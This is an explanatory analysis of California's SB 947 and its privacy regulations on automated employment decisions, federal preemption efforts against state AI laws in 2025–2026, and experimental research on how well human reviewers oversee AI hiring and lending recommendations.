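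The Senate had approved the bill by 29 votes to 9, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). Xinhua reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and potential penalties. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, wanted human oversight and limits on surveillance. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said that workers across the state had demanded regulation of AI at work, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026).

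The employers' argument about cost was stronger against SB 7, which included advance notices. Without those notices, an employer faces costs mainly when it relies on software to discipline or dismiss someone, and a careful employer would have checked the facts then anyway.

Newsom signed three other workplace bills the same day. One requires employers to disclose AI's role in some mass layoffs, and the other two restrict surveillance. His wider package bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. That rule could affect a law firm's use of a general-purpose agent more than SB 947 does, since drafting is one of the main uses of these agents.

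### What the human must do under SB 947

The signed text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), defines an automated decision system as software derived from AI, machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. To qualify, the output must assist or replace a person's discretionary decision and materially affect people. CDF Labor Law notes that the definition is not limited to products marketed as AI, and that the law applies to public and private employers of any size.

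The Act does not define "solely" or "primarily". A manager who dismisses someone based only on an agent's recommendation relies solely on the software. If she also glances at last year's appraisal, she probably relies primarily on the software. The answer is much less clear if she gives the recommendation and the appraisal equal weight.

The burden of proof makes this vagueness less harmful. Once someone has shown that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer without records would struggle to prove either. But the clause refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the Act refers to discipline and termination. An employer could therefore argue that the burden does not shift for a non-disciplinary dismissal, such as a layoff.

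If the employer relies primarily on software, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. That person may use managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews, which may include online customer reviews. But the person may instead use the data that produced the software's output.

That alternative weakens the check considerably. Suppose an agent reports that a support worker closed 40% fewer customer requests than her colleagues, and her manager counts the requests in the log and gets the same figure. The manager has arguably corroborated the output without learning that this worker handles the hardest requests, which an independent investigation would have been more likely to reveal. One can argue that the manager must corroborate the decision to dismiss, and that a correct count doesn't justify a dismissal. One clause supports that reading,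 but others refer only to corroborating the output.

The Act sets no requirements for the reviewer's training, seniority or time, and the reviewer can be the manager who wanted the dismissal. However, the employer may not use output for the decision if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Even a junior reviewer can therefore block the use of the software's output, though the employer could still dismiss the employee on other evidence.

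An employer that relied primarily on software to make a decision must give the employee a separate written notice along with the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied on the system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a human contact and explain the employee's right to a description of her data. The contact must provide information but does not have to reconsider the decision, because the Act includes no right of appeal.

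The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so forty uncorroborated dismissals would cost an employer $20,000 if each counts as one violation. A large company could easily afford that. A lawsuit by the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor is a greater threat, since either may seek punitive damages and legal fees. Employers may not retaliate against employees who use their rights. A union can waive the whole Act in a collective agreement, but only if the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management.

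### The privacy agency's definition

The California Privacy Protection Agency's board adopted regulations in July 2025 that took effect on 1 January 2026, although their duties on automated decisions begin a year later, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT), and Insurance*. The regulations implement the California Consumer Privacy Act, which protects employees and job applicants as well as customers. According to the employment law firm Littler, they apply to companies that have revenue above $26.6 million or process large volumes of personal data, and non-profits are exempt.

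The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to decide "without human involvement". For a human to count as involved, that person must:

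- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A manager who only clicks "approve" on an agent's proposal fails this test, so the agent counts as automated decision-making technology. If she meets all three conditions, the agent does not count, even if its score changed her mind. Colorado's right to review instead depends on whether the software influenced the outcome.

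California's definition used to be closer to Colorado's. The California Privacy Protection Agency's March 2024 draft, *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, also covered technology that served as a "key factor" in a person's decision. In February 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the agency was turning a limited privacy law into broad AI regulation, and that the right to opt out should apply only to decisions made without human involvement (CalChamber, 2025). The agency adopted most of what employers asked for in its final definition.

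The California Privacy Protection Agency also deleted its references to artificial intelligence. One commenter worried that companies would then claim their AI fell outside the rules, but the agency replied that the regulations apply whatever technology a business uses. An agent built on a language model is therefore not exempt.

### How an appeal replaces the opt-out

The duties apply when a business uses this technology for a "significant decision", meaning a decision to provide or deny someone financial or lending services, housing, education, employment opportunities or pay, or health care. Beforehand, the business must explain how the technology works and how the business uses its output. If a human takes part without meeting the three conditions, the business must also describe that person's role, so an employer that uses token approvals may have to disclose this in writing. Afterwards,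 people can ask how the technology processed their data and how the business used the result, though the business may withhold trade secrets.

People also have a right to opt out. If someone opts out before the business starts processing her data, it may not use the technology to make decisions about her. If she opts out later, it must stop within 15 business days.

A business can avoid offering this choice by providing an appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must consider whatever the person appealing submits. The appeal must be easy to use and require few steps.

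Most businesses will probably prefer to offer an appeal rather than an opt-out. An opt-out requires them to maintain a second, human way of making the same decision, while an appeal creates work only when someone is unhappy with the result. The appeal is often worth less to the person affected than an opt-out, which keeps the software out of the decision. An employee who appeals her firing has already lost her job and must persuade someone to give it back.

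But a business can offer a qualifying appeal only if it has someone who can interpret the software's output. If its managers fail the test of human involvement because they don't understand an agent's scores, they can't review appeals either, and the business would have to train a reviewer or let people opt out.

Job applicants get much less protection. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal in hiring if it uses the technology only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. SB 947 does not cover hiring at all. If an office agent in California rejects sixty of eighty applicants without anyone reading their applications, the employer may have to explain its use of the agent but not have to give any of the sixty access to a human. Article 22 of the GDPR would usually prohibit this practice.

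### The office agent as a manager's assistant

Suppose a California company large enough to fall under the privacy regulations gives its office agent to the manager of a thirty-person support team. The agent reads the request log, emails and attendance records, and scores everyone's performance each month. It also drafts warnings, and in June it proposes dismissing the person with the lowest score.

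SB 947 doesn't require a human to check the monthly score, because scoring someone isn't a disciplinary decision. The score also isn't a significant decision under the privacy regulations until the company uses it for something, such as pay. If the company calculates bonuses directly from the scores, with nobody reviewing them, the regulations apply, and the company must give notice and answer requests for information. It doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the technology "solely" to allocate work or pay, and the technology works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

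The regulations don't settle whether a general-purpose agent meets that condition. The same product also proposes dismissals, so on a literal reading the company doesn't use it solely for pay. A business would reply that each use should be judged separately, and could point out that the agency lets employers cover several uses of one technology in a single notice.

SB 947 first matters for the draft warning, since a formal warning is ordinarily a form of discipline. If the manager had already decided to warn someone for missing three shifts and wanted help with the wording, the agent did not assist with the decision, so the Act does not require corroboration. If she asked which team members deserved a warning, the agent's answer was a recommendation, and she must have it corroborated if she primarily relies on it. The privacy regulations do not apply in either case, because they list demotion,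 suspension and termination but not warnings.

Both sets of rules cover the proposed dismissal, and the result depends on what the manager does with it:

- If she approves it unread, the company violates SB 947 by relying solely on software. Under the privacy regulations it also owes the employee prior notice, access to information and either an opt-out or an appeal. A later appeal does not cure the violation of SB 947.
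- If she understands how the agent scores people, studies the employee's record and has the authority to decide, the privacy regulations no longer apply. SB 947 still requires corroboration and a written notice if the agent's proposal remained her main reason.
- If she investigates and the proposal becomes a minor part of her reasoning, she owes neither, though the company should keep evidence of this in case it has to prove it.

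Companies often divide the review of a dismissal between people. A manager may understand the scores but lack the power to dismiss, while a director has that power but reads only the agent's one-page summary. Neither meets all three conditions for human involvement, so the privacy duties may still apply to the company even though two people approved the dismissal.

An agent can also produce its own corroboration. If the manager asks it for evidence to support the dismissal, it could collect critical emails, records of late arrivals and a customer complaint within a minute. SB 947 requires a human to corroborate the decision but does not prevent software from choosing the material. A file assembled to support a dismissal will probably leave out evidence in the employee's favor, such as praise from a customer. The earlier version would have made this harder because it required the reviewer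 to conduct the investigation and compile the information.

The agent's other work mostly falls outside these rules. Even deciding how much to refund a customer is probably not a "significant decision", because the regulations define financial services as things like loans, money transfers, bank accounts and instalment plans.

### What the agent's maker owes

SB 947 imposes its duties on employers, meaning anyone who employs people or controls their wages, hours or working conditions, including through someone else. A company that only licenses an agent does neither, so it owes the dismissed employee nothing under the Act and has no duty to show the reasons for a score, keep a log or build an approval step.

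According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the state's privacy regulations apply to a business that makes automated decision-making technology available to another business for significant decisions. The supplier must give its customer the facts the customer needs for its own risk assessment, which weighs the technology's privacy risks against its benefits. The agency narrowed this duty to facts the supplier already has. It also deleted a passage about evaluating the need for human involvement from the draft rules on risk assessments.

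A provider of a general-purpose agent has good arguments that this duty does not apply. It sells the product for any task, and the product becomes automated decision-making technology only when a customer uses it without proper human involvement, which the provider may never learn about. That argument would be weaker if the provider's website showed the agent ranking employees for dismissal. The duty also appears in a section on businesses that use personal information to train such technology, so it might not cover a start-up that rents its model from another company.

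If the provider processes employees' data on the company's behalf, it has further duties as a service provider. It must help the company answer a request for information by handing over the personal data it holds or giving the company access to it. When an employee opts out, the company must instruct the provider to stop processing her data with that technology, by the same deadline. These duties apply however the provider markets the agent, but they concern data and don't require the provider to make the agent easier for a manager to supervise.

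### Other states

The governor's office called all four workplace laws the first of their kind in the nation, and McNerney's office had said the same of SB 947. If they are right, no other state had enacted a comparable check on automated discipline and dismissal by the end of September 2026. Colorado comes closest, because its right to human review covers employment decisions.

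## The federal turn against AI regulation in the United States since 2025

California's and Colorado's requirements for human checks last only as long as federal law allows them, because under the US Constitution valid federal law overrides conflicting state law (preemption). Since January 2025 the Trump administration has cancelled its predecessor's AI policy, set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, moved to tie grants to states' AI policies, and asked Congress to override state AI laws. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law overriding them, so the state requirements still stood.

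### The orders of January 2025

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, mainly instructed federal agencies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classifies it as applying primarily to government and lists it as defunct. Biden also used a defence production law to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. But the order gave nobody a right to have a person review a private employer's or lender's decision.

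President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. It required agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. A president can do all this alone because an executive order is an instruction to the executive branch, which a successor can withdraw.

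The revocation of Biden's executive order on AI did not change the oversight duties of a private employer that used an office agent to rank applicants, because the order had given it none. Federal agencies did have such duties under a memorandum from the White House budget office, and a new version of the memorandum kept most of these duties.

### Human review inside the federal government

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued that new version, memorandum M-25-21, on 3 April 2025. It puts much more emphasis on adopting AI quickly than the Biden-era text did, but it still sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on matters such as someone's civil rights, safety, job, housing, credit or access to government services.

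For these uses, an agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. It must ensure suitable human oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable. People harmed by a decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memorandum combines a duty to supervise with a right to human review, which most state laws separate.

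The requirements depend on how an agency uses the output, so they cover a general-purpose agent whenever an agency uses it for a high-impact decision. If a federal personnel office had the office agent rank eighty job applications, that use would almost certainly qualify, because the memorandum presumes that AI used in federal hiring is high-impact. Using the same agent to repair the office's ordering software would not qualify.

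"Principal basis" is a narrower test than Colorado's, which requires only that the output be more than a minor factor. An official who treats an agent's score as one consideration among several could argue that the memorandum's practices don't apply.

The memorandum also does not cover AI in national security systems or the intelligence agencies. Agencies can run small, time-limited pilots without the minimum practices if their chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding, in writing, that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or seriously impede critical operations. The agency that wants to use a system therefore decides whether to excuse it from human review, though it must report the waiver to OMB.

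Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the practices to their high-impact systems or stop using those systems. The later order on state AI laws does not mention the memorandum. But the memorandum has modest legal force. It binds agencies as an instruction from the White House and gives a rejected applicant no right to sue. OMB could replace it without Congress, as it did with Biden's version.

### The Senate vote against a moratorium

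The first serious attempt to override state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them. The moratorium covered AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems", so it would have suspended rules on how companies use AI as well as how they build it. Colorado's law and most of California's restrictions would have been unenforceable until 2035. The bill exempted generally applicable laws, such as bans on discrimination. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the moratorium would have replaced the laws it suspended with "essentially nothing".

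The Senate's version would have required states to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of new broadband money. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already opposed the House text. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the provision.

That margin exaggerates the opposition, because a last-minute compromise had just collapsed and even the provision's main sponsor, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, voted to delete it. The vote had no legal effect beyond that bill. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to put preemption into the annual defence bill, but failed.

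### The order of 11 December 2025

With no federal statute imminent, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its stated policy is to sustain American dominance through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". Under the order, federal officials must act against state laws they consider onerous until Congress enacts such a framework.

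The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish a list of onerous ones. The list had to include laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution. The order does not mention human review. The only state law it describes is Colorado's, and it objects to that law's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which has since been repealed.

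Under the order, states with laws on the Commerce list are to be ineligible for certain remaining funds from the federal broadband programme, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Every agency must also consider whether it can make its discretionary grants conditional on a state's AI laws. A state that already has an offending law could keep a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasts.

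The order also calls for a legislative proposal and lists topics that the proposal must leave to the states, including child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. This list limits only the proposal to Congress, although news reports sometimes describe the topics as exemptions from the order. It does not prevent the task force from suing over a child-safety law. The list does not include human review of private decisions.

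### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. An executive order is none of these, and a president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to bind anyone outside the executive branch. Congress can preempt state law expressly, as it did for many employee benefit plans in ERISA. A federal statute can also preempt a state law implicitly if it is impossible to comply with both, if the state law obstructs the federal statute's purpose, or if Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left the states no room.

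The privacy group EPIC, which called for stronger rules in Colorado, has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is right about presidents but slightly too broad about agencies, because a federal agency's regulation can preempt state law if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. The administration's difficulty is finding a statute that gives any agency such power over AI.

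An order can still weaken a state law in other ways.

One is a lawsuit, in which the task force may argue that a law regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment", but a court still has to agree. The commerce argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A rule about dismissing a worker in California is much more local than the pork ban. Requirements to give notice are more vulnerable to challenge than requirements for human checks, since companies can argue that a duty to tell employees about software compels speech. The federal government has already joined one suit of this kind, xAI's against Colorado.

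Grant conditions could do more damage, even though they would leave the statute in place. Individuals cannot sue under Colorado's Act or California's SB 947, so if a state promised not to enforce such a law, a rejected applicant or dismissed worker could not enforce it either. But Congress controls federal spending, and courts require grant conditions to be clear and reasonably related to the grant's purpose. A condition about hiring software on a broadband grant would be open to legal challenge. An elected state attorney general might also refuse to honour a governor's promise.

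Agency statements are weaker. The order tells the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". A policy statement is only the agency's opinion, and since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The theory also fits human review badly, because a reviewer can invite an applicant to interview without altering the score of 31 out of 100 that an agent gave her. The order also asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, although it is doubtful that Congress ever gave the commission authority over them.

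Political pressure works earlier, while a bill is still pending. A governor may hesitate to sign a law that could lose the state a grant or lead to years of litigation. This pressure may have hastened Colorado's repeal, but it did not stop California from enacting SB 947 nine months after the order, or other states from adding limits on AI in health insurance.

### Rules on building models and rules on using them

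Only Congress can remove the state mandates outright, and whether a bill would do so depends on how it defines the laws it preempts. A state law may regulate how a laboratory trains a model or how an employer or insurer uses it. Nearly all the state human-oversight mandates regulate use.

| Step | Where it stands | Effect on state rules for building models | Effect on state rules for using AI in decisions |
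|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | The Senate deleted it | Ten-year suspension | Ten-year suspension |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Binds federal agencies only | Lawsuits and funding threats | Lawsuits and funding threats |
| White House proposal, March 2026 | Recommendations to Congress | Preemption | Preemption of undue burdens |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Discussion draft | Preemption for three years | Mostly none, but lawyers disagree |
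| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | In committee in the House | Preemption on catastrophic risk | None |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | No published text | Preemption of unknown scope | Unknown |

The White House published its proposal in March 2026, as the December order had required. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. The second restriction could apply to most oversight mandates. Colorado, for example, requires an employer to offer a rejected applicant a human review if software influenced the decision, but not if the employer used no software. The law therefore burdens the use of AI for an otherwise lawful activity, and whether the restriction blocked it would depend on whether a court considered that burden undue.

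California's rule on health insurance denials would be safer from federal preemption. It allows only a licensed clinician to deny care on medical grounds, whether or not the insurer uses software, so it applies equally to a clerk following a paper guideline and an AI agent. The White House proposal and the other federal texts would leave laws of general application in place. A state that wants to keep a human oversight requirement could therefore specify who must make a decision without mentioning AI.

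### The June draft and its disputed words

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would prohibit states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The prohibition would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. An exception would preserve state laws "applicable to activities occurring upon or after the deployment of an artificial intelligence model", including laws on the use of any product that incorporates one.

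On a plain reading, that exception saves the state mandates, because the human review they require happens after the laboratory has released the model, as when a Colorado employer rereads a rejected application or a California manager checks the grounds for a dismissal. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* concludes that the draft largely preserves state authority over deployment. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, also expects many state AI laws to remain unaffected, such as those on companion chatbots. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office listed the laws it expected the draft to preempt, none of which is a human-oversight mandate: California's rule on publishing summaries of training data, part of its law on watermarking, and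 the laws of California, New York and Illinois on the safety of the most advanced models.

Bullock disagrees and thinks the draft would "almost certainly" preempt Colorado's replacement Act and some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so there is no direct precedent, and he expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice. His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court found that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Bullock argues that, by the same logic, a state could not avoid preemption by presenting a rule on AI development as a rule on deployment if companies could comply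 only by changing how they train their models.

Bullock is persuasive about the test but less so about how it applies to human review. An employer can comply with Colorado's review duty by giving a trained person the application and the authority to change the decision, without anyone having to retrain a model. The draft's findings also describe its target as state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, which favours a narrow reading. Bullock's prediction is more plausible for the two states' requirements that some suppliers give their customers information about a product. A court could strike down those requirements and leave human review in place, but the reviewer might then have less information about why the software scored someone badly.

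In the draft, "development" covers setting training objectives, training or fine-tuning a model, and deciding before release whether it is safe enough. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, and anyone who does it counts as the developer of the new version. An employer that fine-tuned a model on its past hiring decisions would be a developer. States could not specifically regulate that fine-tuning, but they could still regulate how the employer used the resulting scores.

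Most companies that build an agent add tools, permissions and screens around a model without changing its parameters, so their work does not fit the definition of development. A state could probably require an agent to hold every rejection until a named person releases it, because the provider could add that step to the email software without changing the model. No state has adopted design duties as broad as those in the EU's Article 14, but the June draft would have left states considerable room to do so.

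### The narrower bill and the Senate's talks

Seven weeks later the sponsors published a revised bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which keeps the parts of the draft on overseeing the most advanced models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a much narrower preemption clause, which would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning "frontier AI catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and independent verification, or incident reporting" but expressly preserve "use- and deployment-based regulation of deployers and users".

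Those words would protect the duties that Colorado and California place on employers and lenders. They would also address most of Bullock's concern about suppliers, since documentation for a hiring tool is unrelated to catastrophic risk. According to Capitol Releases, the advocacy group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill.

Neither text offers a federal right to human review in exchange, and neither gives employers any duty to applicants rejected by their AI agents. Both mention human oversight mainly in defining catastrophic risk, which can include an AI model carrying out a cyberattack, theft or assault without meaningful human oversight. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or reach roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10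 billion on AI development.

The House referred the bill to two committees, and it was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

The Senate was working on a stricter bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that negotiators wanted to require AI developers to design against catastrophic risks and to let the government block the release of unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws. The talks involved Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text, so it was unclear whether the override would cover only laws on catastrophic risk or also rules on hiring and insurance. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could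 even introduce a bill before the November elections.

By then the administration had itself begun to intervene in AI development. In early June Trump ordered voluntary government reviews of the most advanced models. Bullock writes that on 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw public access. Federal policy has thus become stricter about what the most powerful models can do, but it does little for people who want an automated decision reconsidered.

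### The argument over fifty sets of rules

In the December order, the administration argues that the United States is competing with adversaries for supremacy in AI and that, "to win", its companies must be free of cumbersome regulation. It says that fifty regulatory regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct beyond their own borders. In their draft, Obernolte and Trahan likewise describe model development as a matter of national economic significance and international competitiveness that requires uniform federal oversight.

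The complaint about different rules is fair. A retailer with shops in Denver and Los Angeles might use one agent to rank applicants and propose dismissals. A rejected applicant in Denver may ask for a human review, while one in Los Angeles often has no such right. If a dismissal is based primarily on software, the retailer must corroborate it beforehand in Los Angeles, but in Denver it must review the dismissal afterwards, if the worker asks. The two states also define adequate review differently. Colorado's Act also covers a firm with thirty employees, which may not have lawyers to handle these differences as a large retailer does.

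But these costs fall mainly on companies that use AI. The laboratories that compete with China have few duties under the state oversight mandates, and requiring a manager to reread a CV does not slow the training of a model. The competitive argument is much stronger against state laws on how companies train and test models, and the later federal bills have concentrated on that area.

Opponents of preemption reply that Congress has had years to protect people and has not done so. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. He described the states as a backstop that has protected families while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said in the same article that a national standard "should protect at least as much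 as it preempts".

In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, the consumer group Public Citizen called the draft a "disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". The AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns that a weak federal standard can work as a moratorium if it blocks stricter state laws.

Steinhauser's test is a good one, and the 2025 House moratorium clearly failed it. The June draft does better on human oversight because it would have taken little authority from the states in that area. Public Citizen's headline overstates the danger to workers if the exception for post-deployment activities means what it appears to mean. If Bullock is right about the courts, Public Citizen has a stronger case, because some workers and applicants would lose state protections without gaining federal ones. In July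 the sponsors added a sentence preserving rules on deployers, which would have settled the question if the June draft had included it.

Some industry groups opposed the draft, as did labour and civil society groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

### After the November elections

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so a preemption law needs support from both parties. In June, Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, written for the technology policy group TechFreedom, that overriding state AI laws would require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and a president who still opposed regulation.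 Members had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

The elections added a further obstacle. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) observes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want what he calls heavy-handed regulation, but that any bill must survive a presidential veto. He sees an opening for a light-touch law that addresses core concerns. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a strict bill is unlikely to become law without the president's support. A bill the president likes must still win over senators who want more protection than he does.

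Deadlock in Congress favours the states, at least for now. Any bill not passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027 lapses and would have to be reintroduced. Colorado's Act and the California privacy agency's duties on automated decisions are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

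## What studies find about people who supervise AI decisions and agents

Even if the state mandates survive in Congress, they protect people only when human supervisors catch the software's mistakes. Legislators have generally assumed that competent supervisors will. Researchers have tested that assumption for decades, with mostly discouraging results, although people supervise much better under some conditions than others.

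### Green's critique of oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is an influential critique that predates the current generation of agents. It examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on how officials should oversee algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some required that officials keep discretion to depart from the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that any of these approaches worked.

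Green argued that restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the controversial cases, because in those cases a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision. A right to human review afterwards leaves the burden on people who have already been harmed.

In the studies he reviewed, officials often used their discretion badly. London police overseeing a live facial recognition system judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. American judges using risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, often overrode them to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

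The usual ways of making oversight meaningful did not help much either. Explanations sometimes led people to trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. Automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to address, persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the machine.

One of Green's main examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by influencing sentences, so judges have no reason to use one if it may only support sentences they would have given anyway.

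He also argued that these policies do harm because officials feel safer buying a flawed tool if a person will check it. When the tool fails, the frontline employee who was supposed to notice gets the blame, rather than the agency leaders and vendors who designed the process.

Green defines oversight as a person seeing a score and judging on the spot whether it is right, and his evidence is strongest for that situation. It applies less to an appeal in which a rejected applicant points out a missing qualification, because the reviewer then has information the software didn't have.

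### Experiments with hiring and lending decisions

Newer experiments have tested oversight of the kind of hiring software that the EU and Colorado regulate. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was a decoy with experience in a different occupation.

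Participants who avoided the decoy had to favour one group by two to one. The researchers estimated how often participants favoured the white candidates under different recommendations from a simulated AI.

| What the AI recommended | White candidates favoured, high-status jobs | White candidates favoured, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% | 54% |
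| White candidates about three-quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Only the white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants reproduced the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it only slightly when it was extreme. Even those who thought the AI's advice was poor shifted their choices towards it. For high-status jobs, the estimated chance that they would favour white candidates fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

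Some participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting task that measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking the test shifted choices towards candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result is weak support for bias training.

Because the four candidates were equally qualified, participants who followed the AI gave up nothing they could see in a CV. Using advice to break a tie is reasonable, and the bias becomes visible only across many decisions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a manager who reviews applications one job at a time won't remove a tool's bias. It is much weaker evidence that she would approve an obviously unsuitable candidate, because the AI never recommended the decoy. (Participants picked the decoy anyway in about 15% of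 trials, which the researchers excluded.)

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The experiment recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had performed well.

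About a third of the professionals decided without AI advice. Another third received advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning had little effect, as participants were equally likely to follow either model. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking its advice.

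Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but were still biased over nationality. With the generic model, they discriminated against women. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission group, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

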